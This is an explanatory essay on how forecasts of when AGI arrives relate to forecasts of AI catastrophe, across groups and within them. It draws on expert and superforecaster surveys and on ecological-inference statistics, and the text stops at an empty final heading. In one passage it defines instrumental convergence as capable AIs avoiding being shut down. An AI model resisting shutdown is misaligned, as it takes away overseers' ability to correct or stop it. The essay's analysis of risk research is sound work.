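# AI timelines and catastrophe forecasts: correlation between groups and within them

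## The two forecasts, the groups that make them, and the puzzle

Forecasts about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) often consist of two numbers. A person's timeline is the year in which they expect AI to become able to do most human work. Their risk estimate is the probability they assign to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

Groups that expect advanced AI sooner also tend to think it more dangerous. AI safety researchers, for example, expect it sooner than most other groups do and see more danger in it. Within a single group, the correlation is much weaker. People who expect advanced AI early often give risk estimates only slightly higher than those of colleagues who expect it late, and sometimes no higher. It is not obvious how both patterns can hold, or whether either is evidence that beliefs about when advanced AI will arrive cause beliefs about how dangerous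 it will be.

### Timelines

Most timeline studies forecast the arrival of some version of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all human work. The wording of the definition varies, and changing it can shift the forecast by decades. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They asked some of them when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others the same question about every occupation, and the combined forecast reached 50% only in 2116. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and Grace and colleagues do not know why they are almost seventy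 years apart.

Superforecasters, generalists with a proven record in short-range forecasting tournaments, show a similar spread. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports their answers from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Their median year for "advanced AI" was 2060. That term meant a single system that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn a difficult Atari game. In a follow-up survey, the median superforecaster gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, with AGI defined as cheap AI that fully substitutes for human labour, or an equally profound economic transformation.

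Those two answers also come in different formats. A median year is the year by which a person thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. A probability by a fixed year, such as "13% by 2070", is how likely the person thinks AGI is to arrive by then. People answer the two formats inconsistently, although both should be points on the same curve of their rising probability of AGI over time. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned half their respondents to give the years by which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half to give probabilities for three future dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. On the every-task question, the respondents who gave years reached even odds after 17 years, and those who gave probabilities reached them after 34. Two groups with the same beliefs can therefore appear 17 years apart because of the format alone.

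Some people doubt that AGI will arrive at all, so they have no median year to give. The Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that runs large forecasting studies, therefore asks first whether AGI will arrive and then, supposing it does, when. It puts these questions to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. The panel defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Supposing that they do, the median expert gave a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying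 these by 80% gives a chance of AGI of roughly 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional median year is somewhat later than 2050.

### Risk estimates

Forecasters give different odds for extinction, catastrophe and disempowerment. The organisers of the 2022 tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that killed more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction as one that left fewer than 5,000 people alive. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median probability by 2100 was 2.13% for an AI catastrophe and 0.38% for AI extinction. The extinction figure is lower partly because the 5,000 threshold is so small. Forecasters in the tournament pointed out that millions of people live in remote places, and that an AI would have little incentive to make the great effort needed to kill them.

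Disempowerment means that people survive but permanently lose control of their future. Someone convinced by the argument about remote places can think extinction very unlikely and still think disempowerment likely. Surveys often combine the two in one question. Grace and colleagues asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" in three versions. The median answer was 5% when the cause was future AI advances, 5% when a limit of 100 years was added, and 10% when the cause was human inability to control AI. Loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to such an outcome, so the third probability should be lower than the first. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but wording alone seems able to double a median. The means were higher, between 14% and 20%, because a minority gave very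 large numbers, so comparing one group's mean with another group's median would be misleading.

In public debate, people use the word "doom" variously for extinction, permanent disempowerment and existential catastrophe, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which is broader than extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* also lists well-known figures' probabilities of doom, from under 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Different definitions could not explain a spread that wide, but they could easily explain the difference between 5% and 15%.

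A risk estimate also depends on both whether AGI will arrive in time to do harm and how dangerous it would be. Conditional risk is the probability of catastrophe if AGI arrives, or if it arrives by a stated date, so it measures only the danger. Someone who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving this century, and a 10% chance of causing extinction if it does, has a risk estimate of about 5%, leaving aside any danger from weaker AI.

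Researchers can also ask for the chance of catastrophe under a given scenario. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the experts' median forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, and 10% if progress is rapid and AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. Catastrophe again meant the death of more than 10% of people within five years.

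### The groups

AI safety researchers work on preventing advanced AI from doing serious harm. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, had 111 AI specialists rate a set of statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.86 on "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", while academics averaged 3.18. On whether catastrophic risks are generally overstated, the averages were 1.57 and 3.27. Only about 9% of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship in Cambridge, so their averages come from about ten people. However, *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes a similar combination of early dates and high risk among a set of mostly junior AI professionals. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters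 gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Epoch AI calls this combination fairly common within the AI safety community.

Machine learning researchers, including Grace and colleagues' respondents, build and study AI systems. Many of them know little of the safety literature. In Field's survey, 70% of the academics had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that capable AIs with very different final goals would pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being shut down. So the two groups differ in what they have read as well as in when they expect AGI.

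The superforecasters earned their title in tournaments of the Good Judgment Project, mainly on short-range questions about geopolitics and economics. There is limited evidence that their skill carries over to AI, or to events decades away. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 near-term questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025.

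In that tournament, a domain expert is a specialist in the risk being forecast. The domain experts for the AI questions are therefore AI specialists, and exclude the experts on nuclear and biological risk who also took part. Only nine AI specialists gave a date for advanced AI, and only 29 gave a probability of extinction.

Economists specialise in growth and labour markets rather than AI systems. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026) surveyed 69 leading economists between October 2025 and February 2026 and treated them as a separate group from its 52 AI industry and policy experts. The institute's longitudinal panel instead includes economists among its "experts", alongside AI scientists, industry leaders and policy researchers. These differences in who counts as an "expert" may be one reason why the panel's superforecasters, with a median AGI year of 2047, now expect AGI slightly earlier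 than its experts do, the reverse of the order in 2022.

### The puzzle

In the 2022 tournament, the domain experts' median year for advanced AI was 2046, and their median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%. The superforecasters' medians were 2060 and 0.38%. The experts' date was 14 years earlier and their risk estimate about eight times as high, and the earlier date seems a natural explanation for the higher risk.

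If they did, the same pattern should appear among individuals. In February 2026, 59 leaders of the AI safety field gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. They also gave their probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Leaders who gave earlier years tended to give higher probabilities, as expected, but the correlation was weak, at −0.25. In a straight-line fit, differences in date account for about 6% of the variation in risk (the square of 0.25).

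A correlation runs from −1 to +1. At either extreme, all the points lie on a straight line, and either number can be calculated exactly from the other. At zero, there is no straight-line relation. The sign depends on how the timeline is expressed. If earlier AGI dates go with higher risk, the correlation is negative when the timeline is a year, because smaller years go with larger risks, and positive when the timeline is a probability of AGI by a fixed year.

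Three correlations are involved, and they are easiest to tell apart on a chart. Each person is one dot, with their forecast year for AGI on the horizontal axis and their risk estimate on the vertical axis. Each group has its own colour.

- The within-group correlation uses the dots of a single colour. It measures whether safety researchers with earlier dates are more worried than other safety researchers. The −0.25 is a correlation of this kind.
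- The between-group correlation, also known as the ecological correlation, replaces each group with one dot at its average. It measures whether the groups with earlier dates are the more worried groups. With only two groups it is nearly empty as a measure of strength, because a straight line always fits two dots perfectly. The tournament contrast therefore gives a direction, and no more than that.
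- The pooled correlation uses everybody's dot and ignores the colours. It blends the other two, and how much of each goes into the blend depends on whom the researchers happened to recruit.

Inferring a relation among individuals from group averages is called the ecological fallacy, because the relation between the averages can differ from the relation among individuals.

### What turns on the answer

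If risk estimates depend on timelines, news about AI progress should change both. A sceptic who sees AI advance faster than expected should forecast an earlier date and become more worried. Forecasters have had plenty of reason to do this, since every group in *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours' review of five kinds of expert, had shortened its timelines in recent years.

If timelines do not drive risk estimates, two people could come to agree on the date of AGI and still disagree just as much about the danger, perhaps because they expect advanced AI to behave differently. Field's respondents differed sharply on whether people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, a question that is not settled when a new AI model arrives ahead of schedule. Academics averaged 2.93 on the five-point scale, and safety researchers averaged 1.29.

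The choice matters to anyone who wants the two sides to learn from each other, because debating the date of AGI is largely a waste of time unless the date is what divides them. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in the 2022 tournament did not materially change either side's views, despite incentives to share their best arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later debate among 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned participants put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical ones put it at 0.12%.

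Repeated forecasts from the same people can test whether risk estimates change when AGI timelines do. The people need to be the same because, as *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) points out, a group's average can shift just because its membership changed. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the researchers behind the scenario *AI 2027*, moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026, so the test for them is whether their risk estimates moved as well.

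## Statistical theory: why the two levels can disagree

A correlation between group averages can differ in strength, and even in sign, from the correlation among individuals. The standard demonstration is the sociologist W. S. Robinson's 1950 paper, *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*. Other sociologists wanted to learn about people but often had data only for cities or states, so they correlated the figures for places and drew conclusions about people. Robinson examined this practice using the 1930 US census, where he could calculate the correlation both ways for everyone aged ten and over.

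| Correlation with illiteracy | Individuals | 48 states | 9 census divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being born abroad | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

About 16% of Black Americans were illiterate, compared with 3% of white Americans. Most people of both races could read, so race was a poor guide to whether a particular person could, and the individual correlation is weak. Averaging over a state removes the variation among its residents and leaves only the differences between states. Averaging over a census division removes still more variation, which is why the correlation rises again in the last column.

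For foreign birth, the correlation with illiteracy changes sign between individuals and states. About 10% of immigrants were illiterate, compared with 3% of people born in the United States, yet states with more immigrants had less illiteracy. *Elliptical Insights* (2013) explains that immigrants tended to settle in regions where literacy was above average. Researchers who rechecked the data in 2011 found that Robinson had used some wrong state figures, but the corrected state correlation, −0.46, is still negative.

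The psychologist E. L. Thorndike wrote about the problem before Robinson, in 1939, according to a passage by Lawrence Hubert and Howard Wainer quoted on Andrew Gelman's blog in *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics* (2011). Selvin later named it the "ecological fallacy", in 1958.

### The opposite error

Robinson concluded that correlations between places are no substitute for correlations between people. Many readers went further and decided that only individual data were worth analysing. The sociologist Glenn Firebaugh calls this an overinterpretation in Harvard Medical School's account of a 2009 reanalysis of the same census. S. V. Subramanian and colleagues, who did the reanalysis, found no errors in Robinson's arithmetic, but he had ignored the Jim Crow laws, which imposed racial segregation. States with segregated schooling had more illiteracy among both Black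 and white residents, and the effect was larger for Black residents. An analyst with individual records and no information about states would have missed the influence of the laws.

Inferring a relation between groups from a relation among individuals is called the atomistic or individualistic fallacy. In a hypothetical example from *Elliptical Insights*, richer people die less often of heart disease than poorer people in the same country. Richer countries could still have more heart disease than poorer ones, perhaps because people there eat more fast food and red meat. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* criticises epidemiologists for often assuming that individual-level associations are closer to the causal truth than group-level ones.

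Among the 59 leaders of the AI safety field, timelines and risk estimates correlated at only −0.25. Early timelines could still explain much of the gap between their field and other groups, because a belief that nearly everyone in a group shares can raise the whole group's risk estimates without creating differences within it.

Inferences from groups to individuals can also be right. Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, work out when they are, using the 1968 presidential campaign of the segregationist George Wallace. In South Carolina, counties with more Black residents gave Wallace fewer votes. It would have been right to infer that Black voters rejected him, since only 0.3% of Black survey respondents in the former Confederate states reported voting for him. In North Carolina, counties with more Black residents gave him more votes,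 so the same reasoning would have led to the badly wrong conclusion that Black voters supported him. White voters there were probably more likely to support Wallace where more of their neighbours were Black.

The inference works if, after allowing for other known differences between the counties, the way each race votes is unrelated to the county's racial make-up. The equivalent condition for AI forecasts is that people with the same timeline have the same expected risk estimate, whichever group they belong to. This condition may well fail, for instance because some people join the AI safety field after becoming worried.

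### Splitting the covariance

An exact formula relates the two levels. To calculate the covariance of timelines and risk estimates, we multiply each person's difference from the average timeline by their difference from the average risk estimate, then average the products over everyone. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the correlation.

For people who belong to groups:

pooled covariance = within-group covariance + between-group covariance

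The within-group part measures each person's distance from their group's averages. The between-group part replaces each person's answers with those averages. *A Unified Theory of Scale* (Huang, 2026) proves the identity for any way of dividing people up. The proof splits a person's distance from the overall average into their distance from their group's average plus the group's distance from the overall average. When the sums for the two answers are multiplied out, the mixed terms cancel because distances from a group's average add up to zero.

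In this small invented example, the correlation between timelines and risk estimates comes entirely from the difference between the two groups. The four members of Group A expect AGI in 5, 10, 5 and 10 years, and put the risk at 20%, 20%, 30% and 30%, respectively. The four members of Group B expect it in 35, 40, 35 and 40 years, and put the risk at 1%, 1%, 3% and 3%. In both groups, the people with the earlier date give the same two risk estimates as the people with the later date, so the correlation within each group is zero.

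Group A averages 7.5 years and 25%, Group B averages 37.5 years and 2%, and the overall averages are 22.5 years and 13.5%. Each member of Group A therefore contributes −15 × 11.5 = −172.5 to the between-group covariance, and each member of Group B contributes 15 × −11.5 = −172.5.

| | Within groups | Between groups | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of timelines | 6.25 | 225 | 231.25 |
| Variance of risk estimates | 13 | 132.25 | 145.25 |
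| Covariance | 0 | −172.5 | −172.5 |
| Correlation | 0 | −1 | −0.94 |

The pooled correlation is −172.5 / √(231.25 × 145.25), or about −0.94. A researcher who surveyed these eight people without recording their groups would find a strong negative correlation between timeline and risk, even though the two are uncorrelated within each group.

Changing both within-group correlations from +1 to −1, their full possible range, moves the pooled correlation by only 0.08. If the people with the later date in each group always give the higher risk estimate, both within-group correlations are +1 and the within-group covariance is +7.5, but the pooled correlation is still −0.90. If the people with the earlier date always give the higher estimate, both within-group correlations are −1 and the pooled correlation is −0.98. In the first case the pooled and within-group relations have opposite signs, which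 statisticians call Simpson's paradox.

Recruitment can have a larger effect on the pooled correlation. If 95% of the sample came from Group A and the mix of answers within each group stayed the same, the correlation would fall to −0.67.

Robinson expressed the same identity in terms of correlations. In a form equivalent to his:

r(pooled) = η₁η₂ × r(between) + √((1 − η₁²)(1 − η₂²)) × r(within)

Here η₁² is the share of the variance in timelines that lies between groups, and η₂² is the corresponding share for risk estimates. In the invented example, both shares are above 90%, so the correlation between group averages gets most of the weight in the pooled correlation. When groups overlap heavily, the within-group correlation gets most of the weight. Huang gives a case in which only 10% of each variable's variance lies between groups, the group averages correlate at 0.9, and the within-group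 correlation is 0.1. The pooled correlation is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

The identity is exact for averages weighted by group size but only approximate for medians. AI surveys usually report medians, so their results cannot be put directly into the formula.

### Two groups, or three, or four

Since two dots always lie on a straight line, the correlation of −1 between Groups A and B says nothing about them in particular. Any two groups whose averages differ on both variables correlate at exactly +1 or −1. To see this in the algebra, let the groups make up shares p and 1 − p of the sample, and let their averages differ by Δt years and Δr percentage points. The between-group covariance is p(1 − p) × Δt × Δr. The variances are p(1 − p) × Δt² and p(1 − p) × Δr². Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances leaves

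r(between) = (Δt × Δr) / (|Δt| × |Δr|)

which is +1 if the two differences have the same sign and −1 if they have opposite signs. The sizes of the differences have dropped out.

The correlation between the median timelines and median catastrophe forecasts of the 2022 tournament's two groups, AI specialists and superforecasters, is therefore −1. The groups' medians differed by 14 years and 2.6 percentage points, but the correlation would still be −1 if the gaps had been a month and 0.01 points.

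With three or more groups, the between-group correlation can take any value, but chance alone often makes it large when there are only a few groups. If average timelines and average risk estimates were unrelated, three groups would still fall into perfect order one time in six, with the earliest timelines matched to the highest average risk estimate and the latest to the lowest. Four groups would do so one time in 24.

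The correlation coefficient is just as unreliable. If the averages are independent draws from normal distributions, the correlation, positive or negative, is stronger than 0.9 about 29% of the time with three groups and 10% of the time with four. To pass the conventional 5% test of statistical significance, it has to be stronger than 0.997 with three groups and 0.95 with four.

A correlation between four groups can pass that test and still mislead about individuals. *Bats, bugs, and babies*, a critique of a study that used county averages, gives an invented example with 16 individuals in four groups of four. The correlation of the group averages is 0.998, but the correlation across all 16 individuals is −0.07, and the relation is negative within every group.

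These chance figures also assume that nobody chose the groups with the answers in mind. In Huang's simulated map data, two variables had a correlation of 0.35 across individual points, but dividing the map into 20 connected zones in different ways produced correlations between the zones' averages from −0.95 to +1.00. Comparisons of AI forecasters are especially vulnerable to this effect when organisers sort people by opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute, for example, designed its debate between concerned and sceptical participants to include a large gap in risk estimates.

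### Slope and correlation

A correlation does not show how steep the line through the dots is. The slope does: here it is the change in the risk estimate, in percentage points, for each additional year in the timeline. The two are connected by the spread of the answers:

slope = correlation × (standard deviation of risk estimates / standard deviation of timelines)

A weak correlation can go with a steep slope. Suppose that in one group, timelines and risk estimates correlate at −0.25, the standard deviation of timelines is 5 years, and the standard deviation of risk estimates is 25 percentage points. The slope is then −0.25 × 25/5, or −1.25 points per year. On average, someone whose timeline is ten years shorter than a colleague's would give a risk estimate 12.5 points higher. The correlation is weak only because people in the group also disagree about risk for many other reasons.

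By comparison, the line joining the two medians from the 2022 tournament falls by only 0.19 points per year, although its correlation is −1. Abel and Waugh (1966), in *Relationships Between Group Averages and Individual Observations*, warned that analyses of averages and of individuals can give substantially different results, especially for correlations. Slopes are better for comparing the two levels because they do not automatically rise when averaging removes the scatter.

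### The contextual effect

The within-group slope is the difference in risk that goes with a one-year difference in timeline between members of the same group. The between-group slope is the difference in average risk that goes with a one-year difference in average timeline. In the invented example, the within-group slope is zero and the between-group slope is −23/30, or about −0.77 points per year.

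The pooled slope is a weighted average of the between-group and within-group slopes. The weight on the between-group slope is η₁², the share of the variance in timelines that lies between groups. In the example that share is 97%, so the pooled slope is 0.97 × −0.77 + 0.03 × 0, or about −0.75.

Researchers who have everyone's answers and know their groups can estimate both slopes with one regression:

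risk = a + b(within) × (own timeline − group's average timeline) + b(between) × group's average timeline

The first predictor averages zero in every group, so it is uncorrelated with the second, and each coefficient measures only its own slope. The same equation can be rearranged to use each person's timeline as it stands:

risk = a + b(within) × own timeline + (b(between) − b(within)) × group's average timeline

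The last coefficient is the contextual effect, the expected difference in risk between two people who have the same timeline but belong to groups whose average timelines are a year apart. Statistical Horizons points out that researchers can get it by subtraction, without running the second regression, and that testing whether it is zero is the same as testing whether the two slopes are equal.

These slopes split the gap between two groups' average risk estimates into a part that the within-group slope predicts from their difference in timelines and a remainder, called the contextual part. Group A's average risk estimate is 23 points higher than Group B's, and its average timeline is 30 years shorter. If the within-group slope were −0.2 points per year, the 30-year difference would account for 6 of the 23 points, and the other 17 would be contextual. The actual within-group slope is zero,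 so all 23 points are contextual.

That division depends on the assumption that the within-group slope holds over the whole distance. Nobody in the example has a timeline between 10 and 35 years, so applying a slope measured over 5 years to a gap of 30 is a long extrapolation. The between-group slope is also less certain than it may look, because with two groups it depends on only two averages. Interviewing a thousand more people from the same groups would make those averages more precise but would not add a third.

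The coefficient called a "contextual effect" may partly reflect the influence of a group's average opinion on its members, for example if safety researchers persuade one another, but it also includes the effects of anything else that differs between the groups, such as training, reading or temperament. Firebaugh's *Assessing Group Effects* shows that a contextual effect is a special case of the overall group effect, which sets an upper limit on it. With only two groups, the average timeline only identifies which group a person is in, so no regression on people's answers can separate the influence of that average from that of everything else about membership.

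### Range restriction

The contrast between strong group differences and weak individual correlations could arise partly because members of the same group tend to have similar timelines, which makes any relation between timelines and catastrophe forecasts hard to detect within the group.

The effect can be large. In a hypothetical population, the same line relates risk estimates to timelines for everyone, regardless of group. The average risk estimate falls by 0.77 percentage points per year, from 45% for people who expect AGI in 7.5 years to 22% for people who expect it in 37.5. Individual estimates scatter around this line with a standard deviation of 10 points. As in Groups A and B, timelines have a standard deviation of 2.5 years within each group and 15.2 years in the pooled sample. The within-group correlation is then −0.19 and the pooled correlation is −0.76, even though the slope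 is the same at both levels and the contextual effect is zero.

The standard correction estimates what a correlation r, found in a narrow sample, would be in a wider one:

corrected r = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here u is the standard deviation of timelines in the wider population divided by that in the narrow sample. In the case just described, u is about 6.1, and the formula turns a correlation of −0.19 into −0.76. If u were 2, it would turn −0.30 into −0.53. A correlation of zero stays at zero whatever u is, so range restriction could not explain the original Groups A and B.

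The formula follows from a simple argument. Widening the range of timelines by a factor of u multiplies the variation that timelines account for by u², while the variation around the line stays the same. That argument needs three assumptions:

- The relation is a straight line with the same slope across the wider range.
- The scatter around the line is equally large at every timeline.
- The narrow sample was selected on timelines alone, or on something related to risk estimates only through timelines.

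None of these assumptions is safe for AI forecasts. Risk estimates can't fall below zero, so they will usually vary less in a group that averages 2% than in one that averages 25%. The selection assumption fails if worried people are more likely to join the AI safety field. Selecting people by their risk estimates can flatten the slope as well as weaken the correlation, and the corrected figure can then be too high or too low.

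Comparing the slopes helps check whether range restriction explains the disagreement. If the sample was selected on timelines alone and the relation is linear, range restriction weakens the within-group correlation but leaves the within-group slope equal to the slope in the wider population. A within-group slope much flatter than the between-group slope would then need another explanation.

### Measurement noise

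One such explanation is that the answers are noisy. Few people have an exact year for AGI or an exact probability of extinction in mind, and the same person might give somewhat different numbers on another day. The reliability of a question is the share of the variance in its answers that comes from lasting differences between people. If both questions are noisy:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of timelines × reliability of risk estimates)

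With reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, a true correlation of −0.50 would appear as −0.32. The formula assumes that the errors are random and unrelated to people's true beliefs or to each other. If someone's mood pushes them towards both an earlier date and a higher risk estimate, the errors are correlated, and the observed correlation can be stronger than the true one.

Random noise in timelines also flattens the slope, multiplying it by the reliability of the timelines. Random noise in risk estimates adds scatter but leaves the slope unchanged on average.

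Noise weakens the correlation most in groups whose members mostly agree, because the same amount of noise is then a larger share of the total variation. If we add random noise to the population with one line for everyone, with a standard deviation of 2 years for the timelines and 5 points for the risk estimates, the reliability of the timelines is 0.61 within each group and 0.98 in the pooled sample. The within-group correlation weakens by almost a third, from −0.19 to −0.13, while the pooled correlation weakens only from −0.76 to −0.72.

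If 25 people make independent errors, their average has one twenty-fifth the error variance of a single answer. Averaging does not reduce errors that everyone in the group shares. For example, a larger sample would not remove the 17-year difference between question formats in Grace and colleagues' survey.

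## Causal theory: what would link the two beliefs

A correlation between timelines and risk estimates could have four explanations. Early timelines could raise people's risk estimates. Worry about AI could lead people to adopt early timelines. A third factor, such as a person's worldview, social circle or general pessimism, could influence both beliefs. Or people could join groups because of beliefs they already hold, so the groups would differ even if membership changed nobody's mind. More than one explanation probably applies, but they predict somewhat different patterns.

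| Explanation | Within a group | Between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Early timelines raise risk estimates | Earlier dates go with higher risk, but visibly only if members' timelines differ enough | Groups with earlier dates are more worried |
| Worry leads to early timelines | More worried members give earlier dates | More worried groups give earlier dates |
| A third factor moves both | A correlation only if members differ on the factor | A correlation if the groups differ on the factor |
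| People join because of their beliefs | The correlation can weaken, vanish or reverse | Groups differ on both beliefs |

A single survey cannot tell whether early timelines cause worry or worry causes early timelines, because both would produce the same scatter of dots.

### The horizon route: more years before the cutoff

Most risk questions have a cutoff, often 2100. The earlier someone expects AGI, the more likely they think it is to arrive before the cutoff, and the more years they leave for it to cause a catastrophe. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, splits the risk for this century accordingly, into the chance that superintelligent AI arrives and the chance that it then causes a catastrophe. If the second chance stays the same:

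change in risk estimate = conditional risk × change in P(AGI by 2100)

Suppose two people both put the conditional risk at 30%. One raises her probability of AGI by 2100 from 96% to 98%, which raises her risk estimate by 0.6 percentage points, from 28.8% to 29.4%. The other raises his from 40% to 75%, which raises his risk estimate by 10.5 points, from 12% to 22.5%. Both calculate the risk the same way, but only his change would be noticeable in a survey.

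A real link can therefore be almost invisible among people who all expect AGI soon. The 59 field leaders in the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* all gave median years between 2027 and 2045. Most of them are presumably close to certain of AGI by 2100, so the horizon route predicts hardly any correlation among them. The link should be much easier to see among people who disagree about whether AGI will arrive this century.

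This calculation treats AGI as a danger that the world faces once, on arrival. McAleese, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, calls this a step risk and contrasts it with a state risk, which accumulates as long as the world is exposed to it, like the risk of an asteroid strike. If AGI brings a state risk, an earlier arrival also adds years of exposure. At a risk of 0.5% per year, the total risk by 2100 would be 28% if AGI arrived in 2035 and 18% if it arrived in 2060. But moving the date from 2036 to 2031 would add less than two percentage points.

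The horizon route can explain only part of the eightfold gap in extinction estimates between the 2022 tournament's AI specialists and superforecasters. The superforecasters' median year for advanced AI was 2060, so a typical superforecaster gave it at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2100. Even if the specialists were certain it would arrive by then, this difference could at most double their risk estimate relative to the superforecasters', assuming that the danger comes on arrival. The rest of the gap would have to come from differences in conditional risk. The horizon route could explain more if the danger comes only from AI that fully replaces human labour, since superforecasters thought such AI much less likely.

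One way to test the horizon route is to move the cutoff. If two people disagree only about when AGI will arrive, their risk estimates should converge as the cutoff moves later, because eventually both expect AGI to arrive before it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's debate between concerned and sceptical participants, the two sides were about 20 percentage points apart on an existential catastrophe by 2100. For severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, the concerned side gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. The smaller gap fits the horizon route, but the second question also counted major population declines and very low self-reported well-being, so the longer period may explain only part of the convergence.

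### The preparation route: less time for safety work

Early AGI also leaves less time to learn how to make it safe. Unlike the horizon route, this raises the risk of catastrophe given AGI, so it would matter even if a question had no cutoff.

McAleese tries to estimate the size of the effect, starting with the risk if someone had built superintelligent AI in 2022. He thinks the risk could be 90% or higher with no work at all on alignment, the problem of giving AI goals compatible with human ones. Toby Ord estimates a 10% risk for the century, but he assumes that people make a serious effort to reduce the danger. Researchers had done some work by 2022, but not much, so McAleese picks 50%. He then guesses that each further year of alignment research removes about one percentage point, which amounts to guessing that the problem would take 50 years to solve. On these figures, superintelligence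 would carry a 40% risk in 2032 and a 10% risk in 2062.

The straight line is also a guess. Progress would slow if researchers solved the easy problems first. It would speed up if more people joined the field, or if the research became more relevant as the AI it studies became more like the final system. McAleese assumes that these influences roughly cancel out, and calls his estimates very uncertain.

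Even an effect this large would produce only a weak correlation among people with similar timelines. The middle half of the safety leaders' dates ran from 2031 to 2036, which implies a standard deviation of about 3.7 years if the dates are normally distributed. Their risk estimates had a standard deviation of 24 points. If all of them accepted McAleese's one point per year, and timelines had no other connection with risk, the correlation would be −1 × 3.7/24, or about −0.15. The actual correlation was −0.25. So a weak correlation in such a group is not evidence that its members think timing is unimportant.

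People may well disagree about how much each extra year of preparation lowers the risk. Those who think alignment is either easy or hopeless expect extra time to make little difference. Preparation time links the two beliefs most strongly for people who think the problem is hard but solvable. Surveys can measure this directly by asking each person to estimate the risk if AGI arrives by one date, and again if it arrives by another.

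#### When delay adds risk

A safe superintelligence could protect people from other dangers, so delaying it would leave them exposed for longer. McAleese weighs this against the benefit of another year of alignment research. Using Ord's estimates, he puts the combined state risk from nuclear war, climate change, natural disasters and similar dangers at about 0.003% per year, roughly 1/300 of the one percentage point of risk that a year of research removes. If these were the only other dangers, a long delay would be well worth it.

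The risk from other new technologies is a more serious objection. Ord gives engineered pandemics a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. McAleese adds Ord's figures for other and unforeseen human-made risks and gets a total of about 8%, close to Ord's 10% for AI. If superintelligence arrives late, people may have to get through those dangers without its help and then face AI as well. McAleese concludes that delay probably still reduces total risk at first. But if alignment research has diminishing returns, another year of it will eventually remove less risk than the other technologies add.

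Most of this argument concerns total existential risk, but the surveys' risk estimates cover only catastrophes that AI causes. A forecaster could believe that delay raises total risk and still give a lower AI risk estimate for a later arrival. Some of McAleese's points do apply to AI risk, though. If hardware keeps getting cheaper while software lags behind, many small teams may be able to build superintelligence as soon as anyone can, including some that can't afford safety staff. War between great powers could also destroy the cooperation that safety depends on. Someone who gives these possibilities a lot of weight could reasonably think that later AGI is more dangerous, and their answers would weaken the correlation in any group they belonged to.

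### Telling people that AI is near

An experiment could show whether early timelines cause worry, since random assignment makes other differences between the groups unlikely. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarises one by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, with 2,440 US adults. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group, and a fourth read no forecast. Taken together, the three groups that read a forecast were more concerned about technological unemployment than the fourth, but a shorter timeline generally did not raise concern more than a longer one.

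Only the 2060 date significantly increased worry about job loss by itself, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Menon and Zhang suggest that participants may have found it more credible than the claims of imminent disruption. Participants barely changed their own expectations of when jobs would disappear, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when someone comes to expect AI sooner. It also measured worry about unemployment, to which neither a 2100 cutoff nor the time available for alignment research is relevant.

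### From worry to early dates

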